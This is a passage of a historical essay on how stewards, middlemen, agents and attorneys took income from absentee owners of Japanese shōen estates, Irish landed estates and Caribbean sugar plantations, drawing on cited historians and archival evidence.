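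If the jitō broke the contract, the proprietor could sue for the arrears, but the jitō generally kept the contract and often got easy terms for repayment. The alternative was to divide the land, a settlement called *shitaji chūbun*. The parties drew a line across a map, usually giving each side half, and neither could interfere on the other's side. This displaced the proprietor from the jitō's part, which the jitō now held outright. Yet Mass finds that proprietors proposed most of these divisions, while jitō often resisted them. A jitō with a contract controlled the whole estate and could fall behind on his payments, whereas a division made him give up part of the land for good. One jitō family that had accepted a division in 1237 tried sixty years later to exchange it for a contract.

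### The Ōyama estate

Tōji, a large temple in Kyoto, owned the Ōyama estate in the hills of Tanba province to the west. In 1266 the estate's *jitō* (steward), Nakazawa Motosada, whose family came from the east, contracted to deliver 200 *koku* of rice a year, with some fruit and other goods. The deliveries repeatedly failed to arrive. In 1295 the two sides divided the estate, and the temple kept 25 *chō* of rice fields and 5 of dry fields, in three places.

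Collecting 200 *koku* from those rice fields would have required 80 *shō* per *tan*, at least twice what Ōyama Kyōhei gives as the usual maximum for ordinary land. So the temple had almost certainly accepted a smaller income on paper in return for land with no jitō.

The peasants then began to bargain. Those of Ichiidani, the largest of the three places, kept asking for lower dues until the temple made a contract with them in 1318 that cut the dues to about 60 per cent of the old level. The peasants surveyed the fields themselves, and each of them signed the contract. Ōyama Kyōhei's *Kamakura jidai no sonraku ketsugō* ("Village Ties in the Kamakura Period") traces their strength to a village community that had grown up around managing an irrigation pond.

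The jitō took a large part of Ōyama in 1295 but did not take the rest, which the Tōji kept until the early 16th century. In the 15th century the peasants often paid the temple only some of their dues, and in some years none. By then the military governor of the province was also taxing the estate, and after about 1425 he collected more from it than the temple did.

### War, governors and the half-tax

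The Kamakura shogunate fell in 1333. The Ashikaga family founded a new one in Kyoto, and from 1336 to 1392 two rival imperial courts were at war. The new shogunate also wanted to protect the estates, but it had less power to enforce its judgments. In 1346 it made each province's military governor, or *shugo*, responsible for enforcing them, so proprietors now depended on men who wanted the estates' income for their own troops.

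In 1352 the shogunate allowed governors in three provinces to take half of the dues from certain nobles' estates for military supplies. This half-tax, or *hanzei*, was meant for a single harvest. It soon spread to eight provinces, and in 1368 a new decree allowed governors throughout the country to divide the land itself on a regular basis. The governors gave the proceeds to local warriors, who became their followers.

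The 1368 decree did not apply to temple and shrine lands, but the Tōji still lost half of its income from Niimi, in western Japan, to the half-tax. It had already divided the estate with a jitō in the Kamakura period, so the figures below cover only the part it kept.

| The Tōji's income from Niimi | *Kan* a year |
|---|---|
| Its share before the half-tax | 370 |
| After the governor took half | 185 |
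| Promised by a local warrior in 1401 | 60 |
| Promised by another warrior, 1441–60 | 150 |
| Delivered by him on average, 1441–60 | about 40 |

Both warriors were followers of the Hosokawa, a family of governors. The Tōji repeatedly dismissed such managers, but their replacements were usually no better. Other proprietors turned to monks skilled in finance, who kept a fifth of what they contracted to deliver, or to moneylenders who had lent against the next year's dues.

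Governors also took over whole estates by contract. In 1402 Yamana Tokihiro promised the monastery of Mount Kōya 1,000 *koku* a year from Ōta, an estate with about 600 *chō* of rice fields. At some point between 1429 and 1441 the arrears stood at 20,600 *koku*, more than twenty years' deliveries.

### How much did the stewards take?

How proprietors lost control depended partly on the region. In the east, many jitō had more power than the proprietors well before the wars of the 14th century. The same seems to be true of parts of Kyushu. In *Land Administration in Medieval Japan*, Fröhlich (2003) finds that on Ito, an estate in the north of the island, the central proprietors' administration declined in the 13th century while local managers gained power. Around Kyoto, where some estates never had a warrior as jitō, proprietors kept real control for much longer.

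The Tōji's holdings give a rougher test within one owner's property. The temple had at least 71 estates when the 14th-century wars began. Nagahara counts 32 that it held in name only, mostly estates where it had just the patron's share and relied on another absentee to pass the money on. Fourteen kept paying fairly steadily during the wars, though none paid in full. Four of these had no warrior jitō. The temple had already divided another four with a warrior jitō, and on three more it held the jitō's rights itself. So on at least eleven of the fourteen, the temple did not have to share its part of the land with a warrior jitō. This suggests that jitō did much of the damage, and that proprietors were often better off giving up part of an estate to be rid of one. The evidence is not conclusive, because the four estates that had no warrior jitō were also close to the temple.

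Still, an owner could lose income from a nearby estate that had no jitō. The Tōji temple held all the main rights to Kamikuze, which was four kilometres away. Kamikuze's peasants owed nearly 230 *koku* a year. From 1408 they demanded reductions for drought, wind and flood, sometimes crowding into the temple every day until it agreed. In 1435 they won a reduction of 62 *koku*, over a quarter of the total.

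Jitō are also hard to separate from later local lords, because some were the same families. The Mōri had been jitō of Yoshida, in western Japan, since the Kamakura period. During the 14th century they moved their main household there and made it the centre of their power. By the early 15th century they paid the proprietor, a Kyoto shrine, dues on at most 40 *chō*, while they levied their own taxes on more than 600. The post of jitō had given the family its foothold, but they could keep nearly all the income only because Kamakura's courts had collapsed.

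Adolphson and Ramseyer argue that landholders had first given up their titles in exchange for protection. If so, the governors took a share of the harvest and also undermined that exchange, because a temple that could not keep a governor's tax collectors off an estate had little left to offer the people who lived there.

The Ōnin War of 1467–77 broke the Ashikaga shogunate's remaining hold on the provinces, and regional warlords took over most of the country. Some estates near Kyoto and Nara survived. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who reunified Japan, surveyed its farmland between 1582 and 1598 and made the village the unit of taxation everywhere, which abolished the last of the shōen. The nobles and temples that still had estates were given new holdings with a somewhat lower assessed income in exchange.

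## Who kept the rent when Irish landlords let to middlemen?

Irish landlords in the 18th century were far less likely than Kyoto's temples to lose their land to the men who ran it, because they could rely on the courts to uphold their titles. But they could sign away much of the land's income in a single lease. Many let large tracts to middlemen at a fixed "head rent", and the middlemen kept whatever their subtenants paid above it as "profit rent". Nearly every farmer was a tenant. Even in 1870, 97 per cent of the land belonged to owners who rented it out, according to History Home's *Land-holding in Ireland 1760-1880*.

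### Few tenants and long leases

According to Maguire's *Subdivision and Subletting of Holdings*, a few wealthy tenants could guarantee a landlord a steady income without much trouble, which suited absentees whose land was far from markets or hard to manage. Such tenants were scarce. The Ulster Historical Foundation notes that the disorder of the late 17th century left more tenants without leases, and that most people who farmed without one were very poor. A landlord who let directly to a hundred of them needed someone to collect the rents, and many would stop paying after a bad harvest, while a gentleman with cattle and credit could pay even in bad years.

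He expected a long lease in return. Common terms were 31 years or three lives, and a lease for lives ran until the last of three named people died. Many leases combined lives with a term of years, and one landowner called such a lease "eternity in parchment". Maguire reckons that a typical 18th-century lease of this kind lasted up to half a century or more. In the town of Bantry in west Cork, Tim Sullivan took a holding in 1823 for three lives or 61 years, according to the local history site Durrus History (2016).

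The penal laws also limited Catholics' leases. An act of 1704 barred Catholics from buying land or leasing it for more than 31 years, so only a Protestant could hold a lease for three lives. A Catholic's rent also had to be at least two-thirds of what the land was worth when he took it. On land worth £90 a year he had to pay at least £60, which capped his starting profit at £30. Under an act of 1709, a Protestant who exposed a Catholic's lease below this minimum rent could claim it for himself. These limits put Catholic middlemen at a disadvantage but did not keep them out, since by the middle of the eighteenth century people were complaining about them on the Kenmare and Lansdowne estates in the south-west. Parliament began to repeal the limits in 1778.

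### Where the increase went

Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who toured Ireland in the late 1770s, put the country's total rent at about £6 million a year. Edward Wakefield, another English writer, put it at just over £17 million in 1812. Both estimated from scattered reports, and wartime inflation explains much of the rise, but a fixed head rent did not rise with inflation. If a landlord let his land at its full value in 1778 and its rental value rose in line with these totals, by 1812 he was receiving about a third of that value.

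The middleman did not always collect the rest. If he sublet from year to year he could raise his rents at once, but if he had granted long leases, the increase went to his tenants. Even a tenant with no lease could capture some of it when his landlord charged less than the land would fetch. In 1844 John O'Sullivan, the parish priest of Kenmare in County Kerry, gave evidence to the Devon Commission, a government inquiry into Irish land tenure. DIPPAM's *Law and practice in respect to the occupation of land in Ireland*, an online copy of the evidence, records him saying that one man had paid £35 to take over a plot held without a lease at £2 5s a year. That was more than fifteen years' rent, and it went to the outgoing tenant, not the landlord.

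### Trinity College's lands

Trinity College Dublin could hardly have been a resident landlord. Its estates covered 190,000 acres and housed 71,000 people in 1843, according to Walsh's *TCD's Forgotten Tenantry* (2025). MacCarthy's *The Trinity College estates, 1800-1923* (1992) places them in 16 counties. Much of the land was in Kerry, where a 1666 grant gave the College 54,479 acres, according to the Landed Estates database.

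Maguire counts three or four layers of middlemen on College land. Walsh's great-grandfather, Thomas Horgan, farmed at Ballynaskreena in north Kerry and paid his rent to Wilson Gun of Rattoo, who held the land from the College. The Horgans knew they paid more than their neighbours. They called the place "the college land" but did not know what the college was.

The College knew little about them either, if O'Sullivan was right. He told the Devon Commission that College tenants around Kenmare were much worse off than Lord Lansdowne's, who nearly all rented directly from their landlord. He had written to the College to say so, and it replied that, according to the census, more of its tenants had separate rooms. O'Sullivan was asking for money for his chapel at the time, so he had a reason to stress the tenants' poverty. But the College evidently felt it lacked information, because it paid Maurice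 Collis to survey the estates and report on everyone who lived there. An MP told the Commons in July 1845 that this had cost £3,000 (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 July 1845 vol 82 cc52-3*).

That was a large sum compared with the College's income. Walsh writes that its £2,000 of famine relief was just under a tenth of its annual rental. The rental was therefore a little over £20,000, or about 2 shillings an acre. *Land Agents and Estate Management in King's County During the Great Famine* (Reilly, 2010) gives a valuation of 8.3 shillings an acre for the largest estates in that county, now Offaly. Middlemen account for some of the difference, but Kerry also had far more mountain land.

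A lawsuit over one College holding, reported in vLex's *The Estate of Maxwell Close* (1905), gives firmer figures. Close held his estate from the College in perpetuity at a head rent of £1,836 and had a profit rent of £117 after paying his outgoings. The occupiers must therefore have owed at least £1,953, of which the College took 94 per cent and Close 6 per cent.

Close's margin had probably been wider in earlier decades. By 1905 the occupiers were paying roughly the rents that land courts had fixed under an act of 1881, and the courts had generally lowered rents. Close's head rent did not fall with them, because an act of 1851 had tied it to a scale of prices, with a possible revision every ten years. This gave the College some protection against inflation, but Close had to absorb cuts in the occupiers' rents.

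Close sold the estate to his tenants for £52,423 and had to use part of that to buy out the College's right to the head rent. At 25 times the head rent, he would owe £45,900 and keep £6,523, or nearly 56 years of his profit. At 28 times, he would keep only £1,015. A small change in how a court valued the head rent could therefore make a large difference to a middleman with a thin margin.

Some of the College's other tenants kept their old rents for much longer than 31 years. In 1883 the attorney general for Ireland said that middlemen with certain building leases would have paid the old rents for 88 to 90 years by the time their terms ended (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 August 1883 vol 283 c957*). The leases were originally for 40 years, but the College had renewed them. In 1902 the chief secretary for Ireland told the Commons that lessees who had sublet their holdings had perpetuity leases of almost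 all the College's land (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 June 1902 vol 108 c1401*).

### Were middlemen parasites?

Young attacked middlemen in *A Tour in Ireland* (1780). He had worked as agent to Lord Kingsborough at Mitchelstown in County Cork, where he favoured letting directly to the people who farmed the land. Defenders of the system told him that middlemen made the rent secure and improved the soil. Young answered that the landlord's real security was the occupier's crops and cattle, which were on the land with or without a middleman. He thought most middlemen spent their profits on drink and hounds rather than on improvements. He considered those who lived among their subtenants "the most oppressive species of tyrant", because they let for short terms, pushed rents as high as they could and collected them relentlessly.

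Others had said much the same before him. Durrus History quotes a 1755 complaint from the Kenmare estate's records that accuses middlemen of extracting huge rents from "some beggarly dairyman" and spending their time in the alehouse.

However, the dairyman's rent often covered more than land. In much of Munster, the southern province, a large tenant bought a herd and hired it out, with grazing and a cabin, to a dairyman who paid a set amount per cow. A middleman who paid £50 for land and received £110 from a dairyman would appear to make a profit of £60. But if he had also spent £300 on cows and needed 10 per cent of that to cover interest and deaths, £30 of the profit was a return on the cattle.

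David Dickson defended the middlemen in a 1979 essay and later in *Old World Colony* (2005), a history of Cork and south Munster. He argues that they were a mixed group, some of whom supplied livestock and credit, carried the risk of bad years and improved the land. They were most useful early in the 18th century, when few occupiers had any capital. This explains better than Young's account why landlords had wanted them. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Young was writing in the 1770s, when more farmers could afford to stock their own land and a middleman with an old lease might still be paid for a service that nobody needed.

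Some middlemen made very little. Daniel O'Connell, the politician who led the campaign for Catholic emancipation, held a farm and fishery in Kerry in perpetuity at £500 a year in Irish money, or about £461 in British. Denis Mahony, who bought the estate around 1829, took this holding back from O'Connell by agreement. He told the Devon Commission, in evidence that DIPPAM reproduces, that the land now brought him £472 2s, and that newly discovered fisheries had added more than £100. If so, O'Connell had been paying the landlord nearly the full value of the land. Mahony was answering a priest who had criticised his treatment of the tenants, so he had a reason to make his rents sound moderate.

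### The rents that went abroad

Thomas Prior, who later helped found the Dublin Society to promote farming and industry, published *A List of the Absentees of Ireland* in 1729. He named landowners, estimated their incomes and concluded that about £628,000 left the country each year. Rents made up more than half, and the rest included pensions, official salaries and Irish families' spending on travel and education. Fifty years later, Young estimated absentees' rents at about £732,000, an eighth of his estimate for all rents in Ireland.

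Middlemen kept the profit from subletting, and most of them lived in Ireland. When a landlord in London let his land for less than he could have got, more of the tenants' rent therefore stayed in the country.

In 1773 the Irish government proposed a tax of 2 shillings in the pound, or 10 per cent, on the net rents of landowners who spent less than half the year in Ireland. Five great absentees, among them Lord Rockingham and the Duke of Devonshire, protested to the prime minister, Lord North, that the tax would punish them for living in one part of the king's dominions instead of another. Many Irish MPs who lived on their estates feared that a general land tax would follow. The Irish House of Commons rejected the proposal by 122 votes to 102.

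Absentees are hard to count because a landowner with estates in two counties was absent from one of them. According to History Home, between a third and a half of landowners were absentees before 1845, and many of these lived elsewhere in Ireland. Reilly finds that more than half of the largest landowners in King's County were resident, though the largest, Lord Digby, lived in Dorset.

In *Why Ireland Starved* (1983), Joel Mokyr tested whether absentee ownership harmed Irish farming. He compared similar counties statistically and found no reliable connection between absentee ownership and poverty. He was more concerned that Irish landlords in general invested too little in their land. His comparison counts against the idea that absence was a main cause of Irish poverty, but with only 32 counties it could easily miss a modest effect. It also doesn't show how much absence cost the owners, because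 a middleman's profit came out of his landlord's income without making the county poorer.

### Removing the middlemen

Wartime demand kept farm prices high until 1815, and estates could easily find middlemen to lease land and sublet it. When prices fell, the middlemen who had signed most recently were in trouble. Suppose one of them owed a head rent of £500 and had been collecting £650. If his tenants could now pay 30 per cent less, he received £455 and had to find the other £45 himself. While the middleman's money lasted, the landlord got the security for which he had accepted a lower rent. Once it ran out, the landlord could seize cattle on the land, even from a subtenant who had already paid the middleman. An act of 1826 gave such subtenants some protection and restricted subletting without the landlord's consent.

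Middlemen on older, cheaper leases could survive the fall in prices, so landlords usually had to wait for the leases to end. Maguire writes that landlords then declined to renew those leases, granted fewer leases overall and began to merge small farms into larger ones. Buying a middleman out early was difficult. Durrus History (2011) reports that a middleman at Goleen in west Cork blamed complicated marriage settlements in his evidence to the Devon Commission. Many middlemen had pledged their leases to support a wife or children, who then also had a claim on the land.

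Lord Kenmare's experience near Bantry suggests how much a landlord could gain by removing a middleman. A witness told the commission, in evidence that DIPPAM reproduces, that a middleman named David Mellifont had let two districts for £160 and £76 16s during the high prices of the war. Lord Kenmare now let them himself for £230 and £150, a total of £380. If he paid an agent 5 per cent, or £19, he would keep £361, at least £124 more than before unless Mellifont had been paying a higher head rent than he collected. The witness got the figures from local people, and tenants did not always pay the full rent due. The case also complicates Young's picture, because the occupiers' rents rose by 60 per cent after the middleman left.

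Not every landlord could raise rents so far. Dunne (2020) argues in *Gentlemen regulators* that the prospect of peasant resistance limited landlords' control of their estates in the early 19th century. In the east midlands and south-east, landlords and middlemen who treated their property rights as absolute risked violent retaliation, and others gave way when opposed.

### What did the agents take?

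Landlords who let directly to occupiers needed someone to deal with these tenants. Near Bantry in 1844, Richard White told the Devon Commission, in evidence reproduced by DIPPAM, that he was his own agent but that every other landlord in the district employed one.

Reilly identified 90 agents who worked in King's County between 1838 and 1853. They usually received about 5 per cent of the rents they collected, though some had salaries. Francis Berry, the best paid, earned £500 a year on the Charleville estate, and Thomas Murray earned £350 from the Marquess of Downshire. The butler of a great house could hope for about £100 at the time. Many agents also accepted "glove money" from tenants who wanted their goodwill, and some tenants gave a guinea for a lease. A guinea was only a little over a pound, but an agent who accepted one to let a farm for £5 a year too little would cost his employer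 £105 over 21 years.

Landlords tried to protect themselves by choosing agents with money. William Holmes, who became agent of the Purefoy estate in County Tipperary, had to provide security of £1,000, but his employer did not ask for references. Jonathan Pim, writing in 1848, said the main qualification for an agent was the ability to advance cash to the landlord. Lord Londonderry told his agent in County Down that he could not keep a man unable to send him £200 in an emergency. A rich agent could repay what he took if his employer caught him, but he might know nothing about farming. An agent who lent to his employer also became harder to dismiss, because the landlord would have to repay him first.

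Agents often gave estates little supervision. George Garvey, a retired naval officer, managed seven. A farmer with a large holding in the county complained that the usual Dublin attorney came down two or three times a year to extract money from the tenants by threatening legal action. Collis, the College's surveyor, wanted landlords to forbid any agent who earned more than £300 from one property to take on a second.

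The evidence of outright fraud is mostly accusation. In 1837 an anonymous letter told the Rev. Henry King, a landlord at Ferbane, that his agent Robert Nugent was building a house, putting money in the bank and setting up his sons-in-law in business, all with wealth that nobody could explain. Such a letter was worth investigating, but an agent's enemies had other reasons to write one. Reilly thinks there is probably some truth in the local historian Helen Sheil's suggestion that some landlords kept dishonest agents to avoid seeming to yield to secret societies. Agents had reason to fear those societies, as attackers killed at least nine agents in the county in these years and shot or injured another twenty.

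Reilly also found satisfied landlords. Frederick Ponsonby praised James Devery, his agent at Cloghan, as a man "of the strictest integrity" whom the tenants loved. The agents' bad reputation owes much to novelists such as William Carleton and to the later politics of land reform. Historians cannot judge the agents' honesty from praise or abuse alone, and few rentals and account books survive from the county's estates for the Famine years. English auditors recorded what each medieval reeve could not explain, but no comparable record survives for most of these agents.

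Letters survive from the most important Irish land agency of the 1840s, the Dublin firm of Stewart and Kincaid. Norton (2002), in *Sexual Intemperance and Money on an Irish Estate in the Eighteen Forties*, describes how he acquired about 30,000 of them. *Stewart and Kincaid, Irish Land Agents in the 1840s* (2002) shows that the firm supervised large improvements and organised tenants' emigration during the Famine for its clients, several of whom lived in England. Landlords, local agents, tenants and clergymen all wrote to the Dublin office, so the partners could hear about a local agent from people who had no reason to protect him. A landlord with one agent and no other correspondents could not. These letters were a check on the local agents but not on the partners, and the firm's own correspondence is weak evidence of whether the partners overcharged.

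### Debt and the forced sales

The potato crop failed in 1845 and in the following years. About a million people died, and many tenants stopped paying rent. Landlords also had to pay the local poor rate on holdings worth less than £4 a year, so their costs rose most where their tenants were poorest. Parliament set up the Incumbered Estates Court in 1849 and later created a similar one for the West Indies. A creditor or the owner could ask the Irish court to sell an indebted estate. The court gave the buyer a title free of all earlier claims, paid the creditors from the price in order of priority, and gave the owner whatever remained. By 1857 the sales had raised more than £20 million.

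An invented estate with £5,000 a year in rents shows why so many owners ended up there.

| | Ordinary year | Famine year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent collected | £5,000 | £3,500 |
| Interest on £40,000 of debt | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Annuities to relatives | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Poor rates | £100 | £600 |
| Agent's commission at 5 per cent | £250 | £175 |
| Left for the owner | £1,650 | –£275 |

This owner would still have been £100 short if his agent had worked for nothing. Without the debt, he would have had £1,725 to live on in the worst year.

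Real debts could be this large well before the Famine. A court put a receiver in charge of the Bantry estate's rents in 1837 over a debt of £46,153, according to Durrus History. At 5 per cent, the interest would have been about £2,300 a year. An agent on a 5 per cent commission would have had to collect £46,000 in rent to earn as much, which is slightly more than the combined valuation of the five largest estates in King's County. Some landlords had also borrowed to build. Reilly describes a county where owners built or remodelled many mansions in the early 19th century and kept spending when the economy declined.

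Still, managers and middlemen may have helped to create the debts. If an agent on the estate in the table had stolen £200 a year for thirty years, and the owner had borrowed at 5 per cent to replace it, the owner would have owed about £13,300, a third of the £40,000. A lease at a low rent could also put an owner in debt if he spent as though he already had the full rent. The middlemen at Bantry included O'Sullivans, whose family had once owned the land. Many of the larger tenants there prospered while the estate's finances were perilous, which fits the idea that long leases had moved income from the owner to his tenants. It does not show how much of the debt came from the leases and how much from the owner's own spending.

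More than nine in ten of the court's buyers were Irish. One was Abraham Bagnall, a businessman who had helped manage Henry King's lands at Ferbane. He bought a good deal of land through the court after 1850. He became a landowner because other landowners had gone into debt, but there is no sign that he caused their debts.

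## Did attorneys ruin the absentee sugar planters of the Caribbean?

A sugar plantation was harder to run from a distance than an Irish estate. An Irish agent collected rents from tenants who farmed for themselves, but a planter's attorney had to grow cane, boil its juice into sugar and ship the sugar to market, all with the forced labour of enslaved people. Many owners nevertheless left all this to attorneys. By the 1830s, absentees owned an estimated two-thirds or more of Jamaica's plantations, according to *Jamaica's Plantocracy*, a blog history by Campbell, whose relatives included overseers and attorneys.

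### From Golden Grove to London

Chaloner Arcedekne, who lived in Suffolk, inherited the Golden Grove plantation in eastern Jamaica in the mid-1760s. Wood's edition, *The Letters of Simon Taylor of Jamaica to Chaloner Arcedekne, 1765-1775*, contains the reports that Arcedekne's attorney, Simon Taylor, sent him. Taylor was a planter and merchant in his twenties who at first shared the post with an older merchant, Malcolm Laing. The overseer, John Kelly, directed the daily work on the estate.

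Taylor shipped the sugar to Hilton and Biscoe, a London merchant house. In the spring of 1765 he spread it over several ships, usually with 50 hogsheads (large casks) on each. He sent the merchants the weights and the bills of lading (the ships' receipts for the cargo), and told Arcedekne which vessels to insure. A merchant in this role, called a consignee, sold the planter's sugar, sent out supplies and paid the bills that the owner or attorney drew on him. If the bills came to more than the crop sold for, he had in effect lent the owner the difference, and he charged interest on it.

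Arcedekne got his news of the fields from Kelly and Taylor. In April 1765 a flood carried away five of the estate's bridges, drowned livestock and tore up the cane. Taylor first passed on Kelly's account, then went to see for himself and hired 30 workers to cut the tangled stalks. The 220 acres not yet cut when the flood came produced only about 50 hogsheads, and the year's crop was about 370. Arcedekne could not have checked these figures from Suffolk, though neighbouring owners could have confirmed the flood.

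Taylor also helped protect Arcedekne's title. Relatives in Ireland were contesting the will under which Arcedekne had inherited, and there were doubts about his legitimacy. When a man named Burke arrived from Ireland, supposedly to take possession of Golden Grove, Taylor warned Kelly about him. Taylor later heard that Burke had come for a cousin's estate instead and that somebody had smuggled him off the island. An absentee with no one in Jamaica acting for him might have lost far more to such a claimant than an attorney would have cost him.

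### Great crops and early deaths

According to Campbell, attorneys earned 5 or 6 per cent of the crop's sale price, whether or not the estate made a profit. Some received an annual fee. Only the commission rewarded large harvests, and neither arrangement paid attorneys for keeping enslaved people alive.

Taylor understood where this could lead. In April 1765 he told Arcedekne that he wanted to buy 24 men at Christmas. Without them, he wrote, the estate could keep up its great crops only by overworking the people already there and killing them, "which am sure will not be for your advantage". In the letters of 1781–83 that appear in the University of Southampton's *Simon Taylor to Chaloner Arcedeckne, 24 February 1783*, he again wrote that it was ruinous to buy people and have them "worked to death to aggrandise an overseer's name" for a year or two of large crops.

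Taylor called these "jumping crops". In a letter of October 1783, which appears in the University of Southampton's *Simon Taylor to Chaloner Arcedeckne, 6 October 1792*, he said an estate needed three years to recover from one. He expected Golden Grove to make about 600 hogsheads a year without them. Suppose an overseer forced out 700 in one year and the estate then made 550 in each of the next three. The four crops would total 2,350 hogsheads instead of 2,400. If sugar sold at £20 a hogshead, an attorney on 6 per cent would gain £120 in the first year and lose £180 over the next three. A commission therefore gave an attorney who expected to stay some reason to prevent jumping crops, while an overseer who used one great crop to get a better post elsewhere had no such reason.

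The enslaved people suffered most from this system, and many went hungry. In December 1786 Taylor reported that very great numbers had died of want in four western parishes after storms and drought. He wrote that people filled their stomachs during the harvest by chewing cane and drinking the hot juice, but he feared for them once the harvest ended. At Golden Grove he was planting 60 acres of cocos, a root crop that survives hurricanes better than plantains do.

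But such deaths also occurred on estates without attorneys. Campbell reports that traders brought more than 400,000 enslaved people to Jamaica between 1702 and 1807, yet only 319,351 enslaved people, including those born on the island, were living there in 1807. Taylor, who owned plantations as well as managing them, admitted in 1792 that he had tried every means he knew to increase the number of enslaved people through births and had never succeeded. In 1782, he had planned to buy 40 people a year for Golden Grove and give them lighter work in their first year. This plan was less deadly than what he accused Kelly of, but it still relied on buying people to replace those who died.

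### Income on the side

An overseer or attorney could also profit by doing business with the estate he ran. Kelly owned a "jobbing gang", a group of enslaved workers whom he hired out for heavy tasks. In April 1765 he advised Taylor to hire extra labour for Golden Grove, and Taylor and Laing agreed. The letters from that spring do not show who owned the hired workers. But by 1782 Taylor was accusing Kelly of neglecting Arcedekne's enslaved people because their deaths created more work for Kelly's gang.

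The sums could be large. *‘The Curse of the Caribbean’?* (Smith and Forster, 2018) reports that jobbing gangs cost £7 an acre on St Vincent around 1800. At that rate, an overseer whose gang prepared 50 acres a year for his employer would have charged £350, and he could approve the bill himself. In Jamaica, about 6 per cent of the island's 313,000 enslaved people belonged to jobbing gangs in 1832.

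Taylor also accused Kelly of using the estate's mules and cattle for his own work and grazing cargoes of Spanish mules on its pastures. Arcedekne believed him, dismissed Kelly and gave Taylor full control. The accusations are plausible, especially the one about the gang, but Taylor was Kelly's rival. Taylor had also bought Holland, the neighboring plantation, in 1771, and he admitted that Golden Grove's doctor ate breakfast and dinner there every day.

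Attorneys also bought supplies and people for their employers. In 1765 Laing bought 24 women for Golden Grove, and Taylor paid for them until Arcedekne could settle the account. Taylor assured him that no dealer in Jamaica would have sold such women for less than £52 each, or £1,248 in all. That may well have been true, but if Laing had bought them for £45 and kept the difference, Arcedekne would have had trouble finding out. Campbell says some attorneys charged owners much more than they had paid for goods.

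Other attorneys took on more estates than they could watch. In June 1765 Taylor explained that he had not written for six weeks because he had been looking after another man's plantations at Savanna-la-Mar, in western Jamaica. He presumably earned something from each owner, but he could not be at both ends of the island at once during the harvest. On St Vincent, by contrast, Smith and Forster find that an agent typically managed only one property.

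Campbell describes a more drastic way for a manager to profit: he wore out the land and the workforce, advised the discouraged owner to sell, and then bought the estate cheaply. This would be displacement, but Campbell names no estate where it happened. The known facts don't show that Taylor acquired Holland this way. He already owned the Lyssons plantation and had a merchant business with his brother-in-law, so he had other sources of money. He was among the wealthiest men in the British empire when he died in 1813, according to the University of Southampton's *Simon Taylor*. As with Peter Walter in Dorset, the size of his fortune does not show how much of it came from the owners he served.

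### Ragatz and his critics

Early historians of the sugar islands largely believed the complaints about attorneys. Smith and Forster trace this view from Edward Long's history of Jamaica (1774) to Lowell Ragatz, who in 1931 linked absentee ownership to backward farming and neglect. Eric Williams followed Ragatz in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), calling absentee landlords the curse of the Caribbean.

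Douglas Hall objected in 1964 that owners left for many reasons and that their absence had varied effects. Some absentees took an active interest in better farming. Trevor Burnard later questioned how common absence was in 18th-century Jamaica. His doubts are compatible with Campbell's estimate for the 1830s, because the share of absentees could have grown. On St Vincent and the small islands to its south, the share of estates run by agents rose from 59 per cent in 1817 to 74 per cent in 1829, mostly because small estates with resident owners had closed.

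Higman's *Plantation Jamaica, 1750-1850* gives the fullest defence of the attorneys. It compares Taylor's management of Golden Grove in the decade before the American Revolution with Isaac Jackson's control of Montpelier, another Jamaican estate, just after slavery ended. Higman argues that attorneys cared about their reputations and that well-designed contracts brought their interests close to the owners'. But he also writes, in a passage that Smith and Forster quote, that the attorneys' management "squeezed the maximum possible product from the system and the people it oppressed". In his view, owners and attorneys could be loyal to each other because both lived off other people's labour.

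Golden Grove supports part of this argument. Taylor visited the estate, described its losses in detail and kept Arcedekne's confidence for more than thirty years. But his own reports are the main evidence for how well he served Arcedekne. An attorney who sent good reports was also more likely to keep his post and leave a long run of letters. If Kelly did everything Taylor accused him of, a bad overseer kept his job for at least 17 years under a diligent attorney.

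Some owners tried to improve their managers' contracts. In the 1790s the Lascelles family gave managers in Barbados three-year terms with bonuses that rose with performance, and required them to sign performance bonds. Attorneys also began to send owners more detailed records, including lists of enslaved people, crop accounts and journals of daily work. These records made it easier to spot a neglected field or a missing cask. They were less useful against a manager who overcharged for supplies, since he could enter the inflated price openly.

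Higman also found that Jamaican properties under attorneys in 1832 were less likely than others to have stopped production by 1847. But as he acknowledges, the attorneys' properties had the best sites, and most of the abandoned estates with resident owners had few workers and poor land. The attorneys' properties that survived might have done just as well under worse managers.

J. R. Ward's work on plantation profits gives a more direct reason to doubt Ragatz. Smith and Forster count Ward among the historians who found that estates under agents remained profitable, which would be surprising if attorneys had generally ruined their employers. But profit is what remained after the attorney had taken his share. If an estate returned 8 per cent a year on its value but could have returned 10 under a more honest manager, the owner would have lost a fifth of his potential income without going bankrupt.

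### A test on 108 estates

Smith and Forster compared owners with agents directly, using records of 108 sugar estates on St Vincent and the Grenadines from 1814 to 1829. Planters there had to declare their crops for local taxes, and a separate register of enslaved people recorded the capacity in which the person reporting held them. Their "agents" include trustees, executors and tenants as well as attorneys and managers.

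Agents averaged 193 hogsheads a year and owners 144, but agents ran larger estates, in part because successful planters were the ones who could afford to leave. On 46 of the estates, control passed between an owner and an agent at least once, so Smith and Forster could compare each estate with itself. After they allowed for lasting differences between estates, such as soil and altitude, agents made 3.6 hogsheads a year fewer than owners, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a loss of about 15 hogsheads to a gain of about 8, on an average crop of 178. A very large loss of output is therefore unlikely, but a loss of 5 per cent is quite possible.

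An owner might also have handed over his estate because he expected a good or bad harvest, which would distort the comparison. Smith and Forster therefore looked at eight estates where an owner in charge died and left no successor, since such a death had little to do with the state of the crop. Output dipped on some estates and then recovered, and on two, Rose Bank and Reversion, it averaged more under the agent than before. Eight estates are too few to settle the matter, but they show no sign of a general decline.

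The study is good evidence against the claim that attorneys were incompetent farmers. It is much weaker evidence about their honesty, because Smith and Forster had no figures for costs. If an attorney hired out his own gang to the estate at twice the usual rate, the sugar crop might rise while the owner's profit fell. Some owners of St Vincent estates thought their agents were cheating or failing them. Hugh Perry Keane complained of "villainous mismanagement" and crossed the Atlantic twice to put his estate right. In 1824 another owner, James Adam Gordon, sent a special attorney to inspect his Fairhall estate, and the resulting reports sharply criticised how it was run.

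### The merchant's prior claim

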